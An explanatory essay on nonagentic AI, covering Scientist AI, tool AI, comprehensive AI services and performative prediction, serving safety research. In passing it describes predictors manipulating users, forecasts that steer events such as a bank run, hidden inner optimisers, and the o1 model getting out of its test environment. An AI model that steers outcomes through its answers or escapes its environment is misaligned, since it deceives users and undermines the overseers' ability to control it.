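# Nonagentic AGI and the dispute over whether a predictor can become an agent

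## What a nonagentic general intelligence would be, and what is in dispute

Nonagentic artificial general intelligence is a proposed kind of AI that would understand the world at least as well as people do, without pursuing any goals in it. It would take in evidence, work out what probably explains it, and answer questions with probabilities. An agent is a system that selects its outputs for the effects it expects them to have, as a chess program picks the move it expects to lead to a win. A nonagentic system, however intelligent, does not select its outputs this way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that most discussion of general intelligence assumes an agent, but holds that a system could, in theory, be highly capable without being one.

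The motive for separating intelligence from agency is an old worry about goals. Staying alive and having power help with almost any aim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the argument that we can therefore predict a minimally rational agent will seek both, even if we don't know what it ultimately values. The argument would not apply to a system with no aims. LawZero, the research organisation where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio works, is trying to build such a system, called Scientist AI.

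Critics doubt that such a system would stay as its designers describe it. If it were useful, its answers would change what people do, and critics think it might come to steer the world by choosing outputs to make one outcome more likely than another. Both sides accept that a useful predictor's answers would affect the world, but they disagree about whether anything would give the predictor a goal.

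### Inference, scoring and intervention

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed data to probabilities for what nobody has yet observed. Suppose a forecaster has two theories about a new drug. On one theory the drug works and 80% of patients recover; on the other it does nothing and 50% recover anyway. Experience with similar drugs leads her to give the first theory a probability of 0.3, which is her prior. Then three patients take the drug and all three recover. That result had a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 if the drug works and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it does not. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching figure, called the likelihood, and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

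P(works | three recoveries) = (0.3 × 0.512) / (0.3 × 0.512 + 0.7 × 0.125) ≈ 0.64

This is the posterior. To forecast the fourth patient's outcome, she weights each theory's prediction by its posterior probability, 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.5, and gets about 0.69. The firm that sells the drug and a rival that hopes it fails would get the same answer if they started from the same prior and saw the same three patients.

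*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out the Scientist AI plan at length, extends this calculation to theories of the world in general. Its prior favours simple theories, with a theory's starting weight falling exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. If each bit halves the weight, a theory ten bits longer than its competitor starts with about a thousandth of the competitor's probability and can make up the difference only by fitting the data better. No computer can average over every possible theory, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate the result.

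Training needs a score, and a badly chosen score would reward dishonest forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who reports probability *q* receives ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. If she believes the true probability is *p*, she expects

S(*q*) = *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this function is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*. With *p* = 0.69, the honest report scores −0.62 on average, a bolder 0.9 scores −0.79 and a noncommittal 0.5 scores −0.69. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when honest reporting maximizes the expected score. The derivation assumes *p* stays fixed as *q* varies, so it doesn't guarantee this when publishing the forecast changes the probability of the event, which is known as performative prediction.

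The difference between observing that *x* is true and making *x* true, which is written do(*x*), also matters throughout. People who have just taken aspirin are more likely than others to have a headache, yet giving someone aspirin makes the headache less likely to last. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) uses the aspirin example to explain the computer scientist Judea Pearl's point that passively collected data cannot answer such questions without a causal model. The same distinction applies to a predictor's own outputs, because asking what happens if the system publishes a prediction of 0.9 is asking about an intervention.

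### What makes something an agent

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical account of the design, describes agency as having three pillars, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, when the facts alone favor neither. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and removing any one, they argue, substantially reduces the risk. The 2025 paper, which credits the framework to earlier work by Krueger and Tegmark, made the stronger claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers of losing control.

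On this account, a classifier that learns under the logarithmic score has no goal, but one whose designers count one class double does have a preference. Doubling the weight on "the event happens" moves the best report from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so the drug forecaster's 0.69 becomes 0.82. This is a preference only in a limited sense, because the doubled weight shifts every answer in the same direction by a fixed rule, regardless of how anyone uses the answer. The dispute is about preferences like a chess engine's preference for winning, which works by looking ahead.

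*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learned of this, the probabilities would swap and the mouse would go left. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A definition based only on results might count the rock as an agent, because it blocks the pipe perfectly.

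Under the causal test, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished program, with its settings frozen, generally does not. The same could hold for a predictor. A frozen network might show no sign of goals under any inspection, yet its training might have favoured certain answers because of their effects.

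MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, divide the causal picture into freedom to choose between options, influence on the world, and adaptation, which they consider the most important. The word "affordances" can hide the difference between a system's range of options and its influence. They give the example of a language model, which has far more influence when millions of people use it than when only its developers do. Similarly, a scale at a customs post can only display a number, but that number determines which lorries go through. Restricting a predictor to probabilities greatly narrows its options but may hardly reduce its influence.

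The causal test needs care when the system is a forecaster, because some questions are about the effects of forecasts. When asked how likely a recession is if the government publishes a gloomy forecast, an accurate predictor must change its answer if investors become more nervous. The predictor would be steering if it gave a different answer to the same question because of the effects that answer would have. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. Its predictor may model deception, planning and even the downstream effects of its own answers, so long as it doesn't choose any answer to bring about an outcome.

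Other writers use the word more loosely, and some disagreements are partly about usage. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls a question-answering system agentic if it has either autonomous goal-directed control or access to an environment such as files, databases and tools. A simple program that looks things up would qualify on the second ground alone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) instead requires only a certain kind of planning, not any particular opportunities for action. Under that definition, a system confined to answering questions can still be an agent, so the confinement does not show that it has no goals.

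### The argument that inference supplies no goal

The proponents' core argument, put together from Bengio and colleagues and the 2025 plan, has five premises.

1. A prior and a dataset together fix the posterior probability of every statement.
2. The prior weighs theories by simplicity and the likelihood weighs them by fit to the data. Neither contains a term that ranks outcomes as better or worse.
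3. Computing a posterior therefore gives a system no reason to prefer one outcome to another, even when the statement in question is about agents, goals or the effects of the system's own answers.
4. Each question has one correct answer, namely its posterior probability, which leaves no set of equally good answers from which to pick the most influential.
5. An agent selects its outputs because of the effects it expects them to have.

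A system that only computes and reports posteriors is therefore not an agent, however intelligent it is. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate this with the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple down in the same way regardless of the moral character of the person asleep under the tree.

This claim is hard to fault for an ideal calculation, but the ideal leaves out the people who choose the prior and collect the data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a person could engineer either one so that the correct posterior itself led to harm once people acted on it. Their guarantees assume that nobody has done so.

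Whether a predictor misleads people also depends on which statements its probabilities are about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that careful, calibrated inference is not enough to prevent deception. A system that predicts what people will write next should predict lies if its data include liars, so its probabilities can be perfectly calibrated while the text it produces misleads readers. Proponents would instead have the system estimate whether a claim is true, treating the fact that someone wrote it as evidence. This changes the question but not the rules of inference, so their argument applies only to a system that has learned to answer questions about what is true.

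The largest gap in the argument is between the ideal calculation and the trained network. Premise 4 describes a network at the exact optimum of its training, but according to the same paper, no real network will reach that optimum. A real network's answers will differ from the posterior by some error, and the premises don't specify what pattern the errors take. They might be random, or they might bias the answers to many questions towards some result. The comparison with gravity does not help here, because nobody found the law of gravity by searching through billions of candidate networks for one that scored well.

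### Three claims that go by one name

When critics say that a predictor would "become agentic", they may mean that training makes it steer toward a goal, that it contains something that does, or that people use it to do so. The goal has a different source in each case, and the remedy would differ too.

The claim about training begins with the observation that a system can reduce its prediction error either by revising its internal model or by acting so that its predictions come true. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes this idea from a theory in neuroscience. Genewein and colleagues apply it to oracles, AI systems confined to answering questions. An oracle with the goal of minimising its future prediction error has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions. The goal comes from the score, and the causal power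 comes from people who act on the answers and so affect the next score.

That argument depends heavily on the predictions being about the future, because a network that learns from a fixed archive of past events cannot raise its score by changing them. Bengio and colleagues accept the danger and propose a design rule, consequence-invariance, which forbids training from ever favouring a predictor for the effects its outputs would have. The rule also applies to choosing between versions of a network. Engineers often save several versions during training and keep the best one. If they judged "best" by accuracy after release, they would reintroduce the pressure to steer events, even if no version had ever learned from live feedback. So the two sides agree to a surprising extent about the mechanism behind this claim. It remains open whether a developer with a product to improve would keep to the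 rule, though outsiders could check this if they had access to the training process.

A clean training process would not rule out the possibility that a predictor contains something that pursues goals. The network might develop an internal search process with its own objective, which researchers call an inner optimiser. Or the theory that best explains the data might involve a hidden strategic actor, whose behaviour the predictor would then have to work out in detail. Language models learn from text written by people, who have drives, and Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a model that imitates the writing also comes to imitate the drives. They call the general result implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that training produced and no designer specified.

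Evidence on this claim is much harder to get. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that a model like GPT-3, an early large language model, could do something like agentic planning while generating text, without the text revealing it. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way to do serious harm, and that networks that do this are rare and not favoured by training. Their reply depends on assumptions about how training moves through the space of possible networks, and they accept that an inner optimiser that gives coherent explanations while steering the safety-critical answers remains a concern.

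The claim that people use the predictor to steer doesn't depend on any flaw in the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user can write a program, called a scaffold, that repeatedly asks what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds the results into the next question. The paper notes that someone could build a scaffold inadvertently. Language models already work this way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes how a user states an objective, the model drafts a plan, and software executes the plan and updates it as feedback arrives. Because the goal comes from the user and the causal power from the scaffold, every premise of the core argument can be true of the predictor even though the whole system is plainly an agent.

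For that reason, such assemblies are weak evidence against the core argument but strong evidence that it covers only part of the risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this by excluding misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds from their guarantee. Genewein and colleagues expect commercial pressure to push toward such assemblies anyway, because human oversight is slow and costly, and they think the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous.

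Genewein and colleagues write that an oracle which interacts with a persistent world "is an agent" whose actions are text. This reasonably describes the oracle's influence. In the next sentence they warn about manipulation, a separate claim that is easy to confuse with the first. The warning further assumes that the oracle has the goal of reducing future error. Proponents of nonagentic AGI deny that assumption, and the oracle's ability to output text does not establish it.

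### Whether general intelligence includes goals by definition

Some philosophers would object that "nonagentic general intelligence" contradicts itself. Will Conner, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, finds it plausible that anything generally intelligent must be able to apply what it has learned in one field to another, set itself new goals when circumstances change, and adjust its behaviour as it works towards them. Under that definition, a system that only answers questions would not be generally intelligent, however good its answers.

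Conner was objecting to a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current AI systems already have general intelligence. They write that "intelligence does not require autonomy" and give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, understood as answering accurately but only when consulted. Conner thought this far too thin, and he has a point, because the example only restates the view he was questioning. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a related problem. The commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then sets aside some human abilities, such as motor control, as an anthropocentric demand. Planning and carrying out a project of one's own is arguably one of the cognitive tasks a human can do.

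Proponents of nonagentic systems do not need to win this argument over the definition. If Conner is right about the word, a machine that could explain any experiment and estimate the risk of any plan, but never started anything on its own, would need another name. It would be just as useful, and it would still be an open question whether anyone could build it and whether it could become an agent.

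One version of the objection, which a change of name does not answer, is that a system may need goals to become so capable in the first place. People learn a great deal by trying things. Fornasiere and colleagues say that when two theories fit past observations equally well, their system will average over both and have no drive to run the experiment that would decide between them. Since passive data alone cannot settle questions about interventions, such a system would depend on experiments that other people chose to run and on the causal assumptions built into its theories. This need not severely limit the system, because the scientific record is full of experiments, and the 2025 plan has researchers use the system to help design new ones, which they would then carry out themselves. But it could make the system learn more slowly than one that can run its own experiments, and nobody yet knows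 by how much. In March 2026 LawZero described its own system as work in progress, with tests of each component under way at increasing scales.

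## Tool AI: the 2012 proposal for software that answers and does not act

The hope of getting the benefits of a very capable system without letting it act predates Scientist AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) proposed "tool AI", software that computes and displays an answer and leaves every action to a person.

Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a research charity that later became MIRI. The institute expected the first general AI to be an agent that maximised some measure of value, and it wanted to work out a safe measure before anyone switched such an agent on. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because he thought complex plans usually go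 wrong when nobody can test them in stages. He preferred a system that had no goal, so that nobody would need to find the right one.

### Showing the best action instead of taking it

His example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program would cause it to deceive the driver.

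Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows the user A, its probable intermediate effects, and other actions that also score well on P. Programmers can build either kind when the calculation is a separate piece of code, as he believed it was in most or all modern software. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, gave its answers aloud, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores.

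Karnofsky answered the objections he had met so far. Some people had told him that ranking options may require new data, and that gathering data is already a form of action. He replied that a tool treats its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool displays a proposal for collecting them, and programmers can gradually drop human review of such proposals where experience shows that this is safe. Others expected general AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code. Karnofsky thought people could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and have a better tool at the end. He accepted that somebody might build an agent anyway to gain power quickly, but he thought anyone that reckless was unlikely to apply the institute's theory of safe goals, so he saw security as the remedy.

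A tool of this kind is closer to being an agent than a system that only reports probabilities is, because its first step ranks actions by their effects. It differs from an agent because it ignores the effects of giving its answer. Google Maps picks a route because the drive would be short if someone followed it, not because of what displaying the route will make the driver do. Karnofsky's safety argument depends on a general planner keeping to the same restriction.

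### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied later in 2012 that tool AI was much harder and less safe than it sounded, and that building it would take the same skills as building a safe agent. He did not claim that it was a bad idea.

Much of Yudkowsky's reply concerned the search for a plan. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each and picks the best, which no computer could do for a hard problem. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count how many moves a solution takes. It still took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A real planner has to search selectively, so its answer depends on both what the user asked for and which plans its shortcuts make easy to find. To beat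 the best human solutions, it would have to do something like original research, inventing new methods and writing code to carry them out.

Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even an AI which only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". The discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's reply that this was vague and ignored ordinary software, which optimises all the time without wanting anything. Karnofsky had the stronger argument here. A chess engine chooses between computations when it stops examining a hopeless line, but this doesn't give it a preference about anything beyond the board.

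Yudkowsky's stronger argument was about how the tool displays its answers. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. After trusting enough answers they couldn't check, users would ask for plans they could understand, and the programmers might score plans partly on whether users understand them. The program would then have to model its user and select explanations for their effects on the user's beliefs.

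Yudkowsky repeated a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that if it reports certain and imminent death, the patient will despair and end his life. This would eliminate the disease with no treatment costs, so the report gets a high score.

One commenter in the thread put the problem in terms of interventions. A planner has to predict what would happen if somebody did something, and its programmers must decide whether that something is do(people carry out the plan) or do(the program displays the plan). Under the first option, the program assumes the patient takes each treatment it compares, so the patient's despair never enters the calculation. Under the second, each message is an action, and the program picks the message with the best consequences. Karnofsky plainly meant the first. Yudkowsky's reply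 shows that the instruction to "just display the plan" leaves the choice open, but not that programmers would be unable to keep to the first option. Developers also face real pressure to choose wrongly, since one who tunes the displays until users act on them successfully has moved to the second option without deciding to.

They also disagreed about what software normally does. Karnofsky had called tool AI the natural default because most programs advise people. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking the user. Karnofsky answered that programmers had repeatedly found ways to make complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could easily work out why it made a given recommendation.

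Karnofsky later came to agree more with his critics. He announced a broader change of mind about AI risk in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and explained it in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The success of deep learning and reinforcement learning persuaded him that agents might be easier and faster to build than tools, and that it might be extremely hard to see how a trained system reaches its answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. The change matters because his original argument relied on programmers finding the line between calculating and executing in their own code, and a neural network has no such line. Its developers can still refuse to connect it to anything, but they cannot read off the steps it took to compute an answer.

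### Why users would choose agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even a good tool AI would lose out to agents, partly because people would prefer agents and partly because agents would become more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If human approval takes up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, the system can never run more than twice as fast. Approval's share of the time also grows as the software improves. If a program takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it, approval takes a tenth of the total time. If the program becomes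 nine times faster, the total falls from ten minutes to two, so the whole process is only five times faster and approval now takes half the time.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern writes, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to correct them. And people seldom want advice, such as directions, when they could have the task done for them, such as being driven to their destination.

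Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the shift from tools to agents. The pressure to remove people would probably also be weak where human review takes up little of the total time. If a drug trial takes five years and people spend a month reviewing the plan for it, abolishing the review would speed up the process by less than 2%. Trading and chess are close to the best possible cases for removing people, because decisions come quickly and the result is easy to score. Tool AI could survive much longer in work that depends on slow real-world processes, including much of the science that proponents of nonagentic systems care about.

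### Whether agents learn better

Gwern's other argument is that tools would be less intelligent than agents even if nobody minded the delay. An agent can always decline to act, which reduces it to a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting does not help. The proof also does not account for the difficulty of building each kind of system, and Gwern concedes that the agent is harder to build and may need much more computation to train.

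Most of the essay surveys research in which letting a network make choices improved its performance. Some networks choose which parts of an image to process closely, or how long to keep computing on a hard case. In other work, the training program chooses which examples to learn from next, or a network designs other networks. Other systems choose their own experiments in the outside world. Gwern counts all of these as agency, in varying degrees.

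Much of this evidence does not bear on the dispute over nonagentic AI. When a network focuses on one corner of a photograph, it selects which computation to run. That selection does not change how anyone outside the computer behaves, and it does not make the network favor one outcome over another in the world the photograph shows. A predictor could use all of these internal techniques and still give the same answer regardless of what people did with it.

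Choosing data is a harder case. Suppose a drug is toxic above some dose between 0 and 1, and a researcher wants to locate the threshold to within a thousandth. If the doses are random, she needs on the order of a thousand tests. If she can choose each dose, she can halve the remaining range with each test by picking its midpoint, so ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results in which the number of examples needed likewise grows with the logarithm of the required precision rather than in proportion to it.

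A tool could achieve the same saving by displaying "test 0.5 next" and leaving the test to people, as Karnofsky suggested. Strictly, though, that display is an output chosen for its effect, since its purpose is to get someone to run the test. If the system follows a fixed rule, such as halving the range, this is about as little cause for concern as a thermostat. It would be more serious if the system could work out for itself which requests would teach it the most, because its plans would then include people's actions.

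Gwern's best examples involve skills that hardly appear in passive data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a data set of random movements contains almost no successes to learn from, whereas a system that tries its best guess and adjusts can improve with every attempt. Records of human experts contain few disasters because experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a tool that learns only from these records may fail badly outside routine cases. This is an objection to the safety of tools as well as their ability.

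These examples show that learning by trial can be indispensable, but not who has to do the trying or where. AlphaGo practised inside a simulated game with exact rules, and no comparable simulator exists for medicine or politics. Defenders of tools also point to language models, which acquired very broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text. One defender estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, went into prediction and the rest into making it useful in conversation. The estimate predates the heavy use of training on tasks, so it is weak evidence about newer systems, but it does show that passive prediction achieved much more than Gwern's argument implied it would.

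### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, tied agency to ability in a different way in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023). Language models at the time did not seem to want much and were poor at long tasks, such as a novel engineering project or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. Soares thought these were more or less the same fact.

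He used "wanting" in a behaviourist sense: a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks require this persistence because the real world keeps producing surprises, and a system that cannot recover from each one will not finish.

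Some commenters accepted the definition but denied that it revealed anything about the model. One expected most real-world agency to come from the scaffold, which would prompt the model to plan, criticise the plan, execute it and summarise what happened. A calculator remains a tool even inside a machine that pursues a goal, and whether an observer sees a tool or an agent depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, go further and call language-model agents a facade, a pattern-matching network that looks like an agent because engineers have added tools, memory and planning. They report critics' view that such systems have no goals independent of their prompts.

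If the assembled system persistently gets round obstacles, it can do harm whichever part the persistence comes from, and Soares is right to that extent. But the source of the goal determines what people can do about it. An operator can change a goal that comes from the prompt by typing something else, while new instructions may not remove a goal that training has produced inside the model. One way to tell which kind of goal a system has would be to change its instructions halfway through a long task and see whether it still works towards the old goal. Success at the original task wouldn't distinguish them, because both kinds of system would succeed.

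The same difficulty affects an example that Yudkowsky and Soares use in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to their book. During a test, OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment and fixed a fault that was stopping the test from running. This counts as wanting in the behaviourist sense, since the model got round an obstacle that nobody had planned. But it did so to finish the task it had been given, so the episode is not evidence that the model had a goal of its own.

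### General intelligence as a collection of services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the fullest answer to these arguments. Karnofsky had imagined a single, enormously capable tool, and Drexler thought it was a mistake to imagine any single system that capable. Writers on superintelligence had pictured a rational mind with a utility function, which began as an idealised model of human decision makers, but Drexler found that actual AI systems looked quite unlike minds.

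Drexler started instead with where AI systems come from and what they do. His slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) outline the reasoning. Research and development produces AI systems, and these perform tasks, which he calls providing services. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so people can automate it piece by piece, and each automated piece helps improve the technology. Eventually there would be a service for almost any task, including developing new services, and he equates that last ability with general intelligence.

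Suppose a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan. It sends the request to a development service, which gathers examples, then trains, tests and delivers a network. The network only reads scans, and the service moves on to the next order. Together they can handle a problem that was new to both, which is what people usually mean by general intelligence, but neither has a goal beyond its own job.

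This changes Gwern's argument, because trial-and-error learning can happen during development, where the trials are bounded and engineers decide when they stop, and the product can then ship with its settings fixed. Drexler does not deny that agents are useful. The reference entry *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes his description of them as "a class of service-providing products", rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress. Gwern reads Drexler as expecting narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. On that reading, the two disagree about what people will buy, though they largely agree about what agents can do.

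One objection is that a collection of services can act as an agent even if no single service is one. A company might use one service to forecast sales, another to draft a marketing plan, a third to buy advertising and a fourth to measure the results. If a person reads the measurements and decides what to do next, the services are tools. If the company instead sends the measurements straight back to the planning service with a standing order to raise sales, the assembly becomes an agent by the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, even though no individual service has changed. It adapts to the effects of its actions, so it would stop buying a certain kind of advertisement if that kind started to put customers off. Its goal comes from the company and its causal power from the buying service.

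The objection succeeds against any claim that services are safe just because each one has a narrow job, but it is weaker against Drexler's main argument, that general capability does not *require* an agent. The company closed the loop for commercial reasons and could have had excellent forecasts and plans without doing so. Drexler also seems to have expected such loops. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he wrote that he did not mean to disregard concerns about agents and took their importance for granted.

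Building an agent out of services has one advantage over training a single network to do everything. The plan passes from one service to another, so an auditor can read it on the way and an operator can cut the connection. This advantage lasts only as long as the messages stay readable and somebody reads them. Gwern's arithmetic about delay also applies to the auditor.

### How the economic forecast stands

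*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's remark that tools should be the default picture of general AI as a testable forecast, and presents it alongside replies by Yudkowsky and Gwern. By late 2026 that forecast looks poor. The leading AI companies sell agents and compete to make them more independent. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is because customers want agents and building them makes business sense, which is the reason Gwern would have given. Gardner and Baulin, who would like the field to explore alternatives, describe the growth of agentic systems as rapid.

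The spread of agents does not by itself confirm everything Gwern predicted, though. He expected people to drop out of decision-making, but a firm can adopt an agent and still have people approve its actions. If the agent drafts purchase orders and a clerk signs each one, the firm is using something close to Karnofsky's tool. Counts of firms that use agents do not separate these cases from those in which no one approves the agent's actions.

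The length of the tasks that agents can complete is more informative, because it changes how much time supervision takes. Suppose an agent needs approval after every ten minutes' worth of human work. A task that would take a person eight hours then needs 48 approvals, which at two minutes each take more than an hour and a half. Few employers would pay for that once the agent usually got things right. They would approve the plan at the start and inspect the result at the end, after the agent had taken every action in between. Any proposal for nonagentic AI has to compete with that arrangement, and Bengio and colleagues' answer is to use a predictor to check what agents do.

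## A forecaster whose forecasts change what happens

When people act on a predictor's answers, the answers can change the events they are about. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, is about the makers of a general-purpose prediction machine. They train it to reduce its errors, then argue about whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. One engineer thinks the question is confused, because the machine's answer is just its prediction, with no separate step to work out what effect the answer will have. But in the records, a prediction that came true only because the machine announced it looks the same as any other good prediction, so training has nothing to correct.

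Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability *p*, and let *f*(*p*) be the event's true probability once people have heard the announcement. If the event is rain tomorrow, *f*(*p*) is the same for every *p*, but if it is an election result or a change in a share price, *f*(*p*) may depend on *p*. A forecast is a fixed point if *p* = *f*(*p*), which means that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it.

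Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only when the forecast does not affect what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event.

### Two accurate forecasts of one bank run

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected loss is

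*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures inaccuracy. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the loss that even a perfect forecaster suffers because the event is uncertain. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. A weather forecaster cannot change this uncertainty, so she can improve her score only by being more accurate. A forecaster who influences the event can also improve her score by making the event more predictable.

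Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 0.5, most depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.30. If it is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability is 0.98. Both 0.30 and 0.98 are therefore fixed points, meaning that either forecast would be accurate if published. But the expected loss is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for a forecast of 0.30 and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for a forecast of 0.98. A forecaster that minimises the loss it actually incurs will therefore choose 0.98, which makes a run much more likely than a forecast of 0.30 would.

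The score favours whichever outcome a forecast can make more certain, whether or not that outcome is a disaster. If a reassuring forecast made the probability of a run 0.01, the same forecaster would reassure everyone, for a loss of 0.0099. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a smoother version of the bank run, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The losses at those points are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so among the accurate forecasts the Brier score ranks 0.1 and 0.9 equally, and both above 0.6.

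The bank run is also a problem for the argument that inference supplies no goal, because that argument assumes each question has a single correct answer. The question "How likely is a run, given that the newspaper will print your answer?" has two. Proponents can repair the premise by asking a more specific question, such as "How likely is a run if the newspaper prints 0.30?", which has only one. But then somebody else has to decide what the newspaper prints. If the predictor decides, it can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy alone, so something else determines its choice and therefore whether the bank fails.

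### When the best score goes to a false forecast

The forecast in the bank run is accurate, but accuracy is not guaranteed either. Suppose a shop will accept a new payment app only if the owner expects other shops to accept it, and the probability that the app catches on is *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only fixed point is 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Substituting *f*(*p*) for *q* in the formula for the loss gives 0.1 + 0.6*p* − 0.6*p*².

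| Announced probability | True probability afterwards | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.2125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

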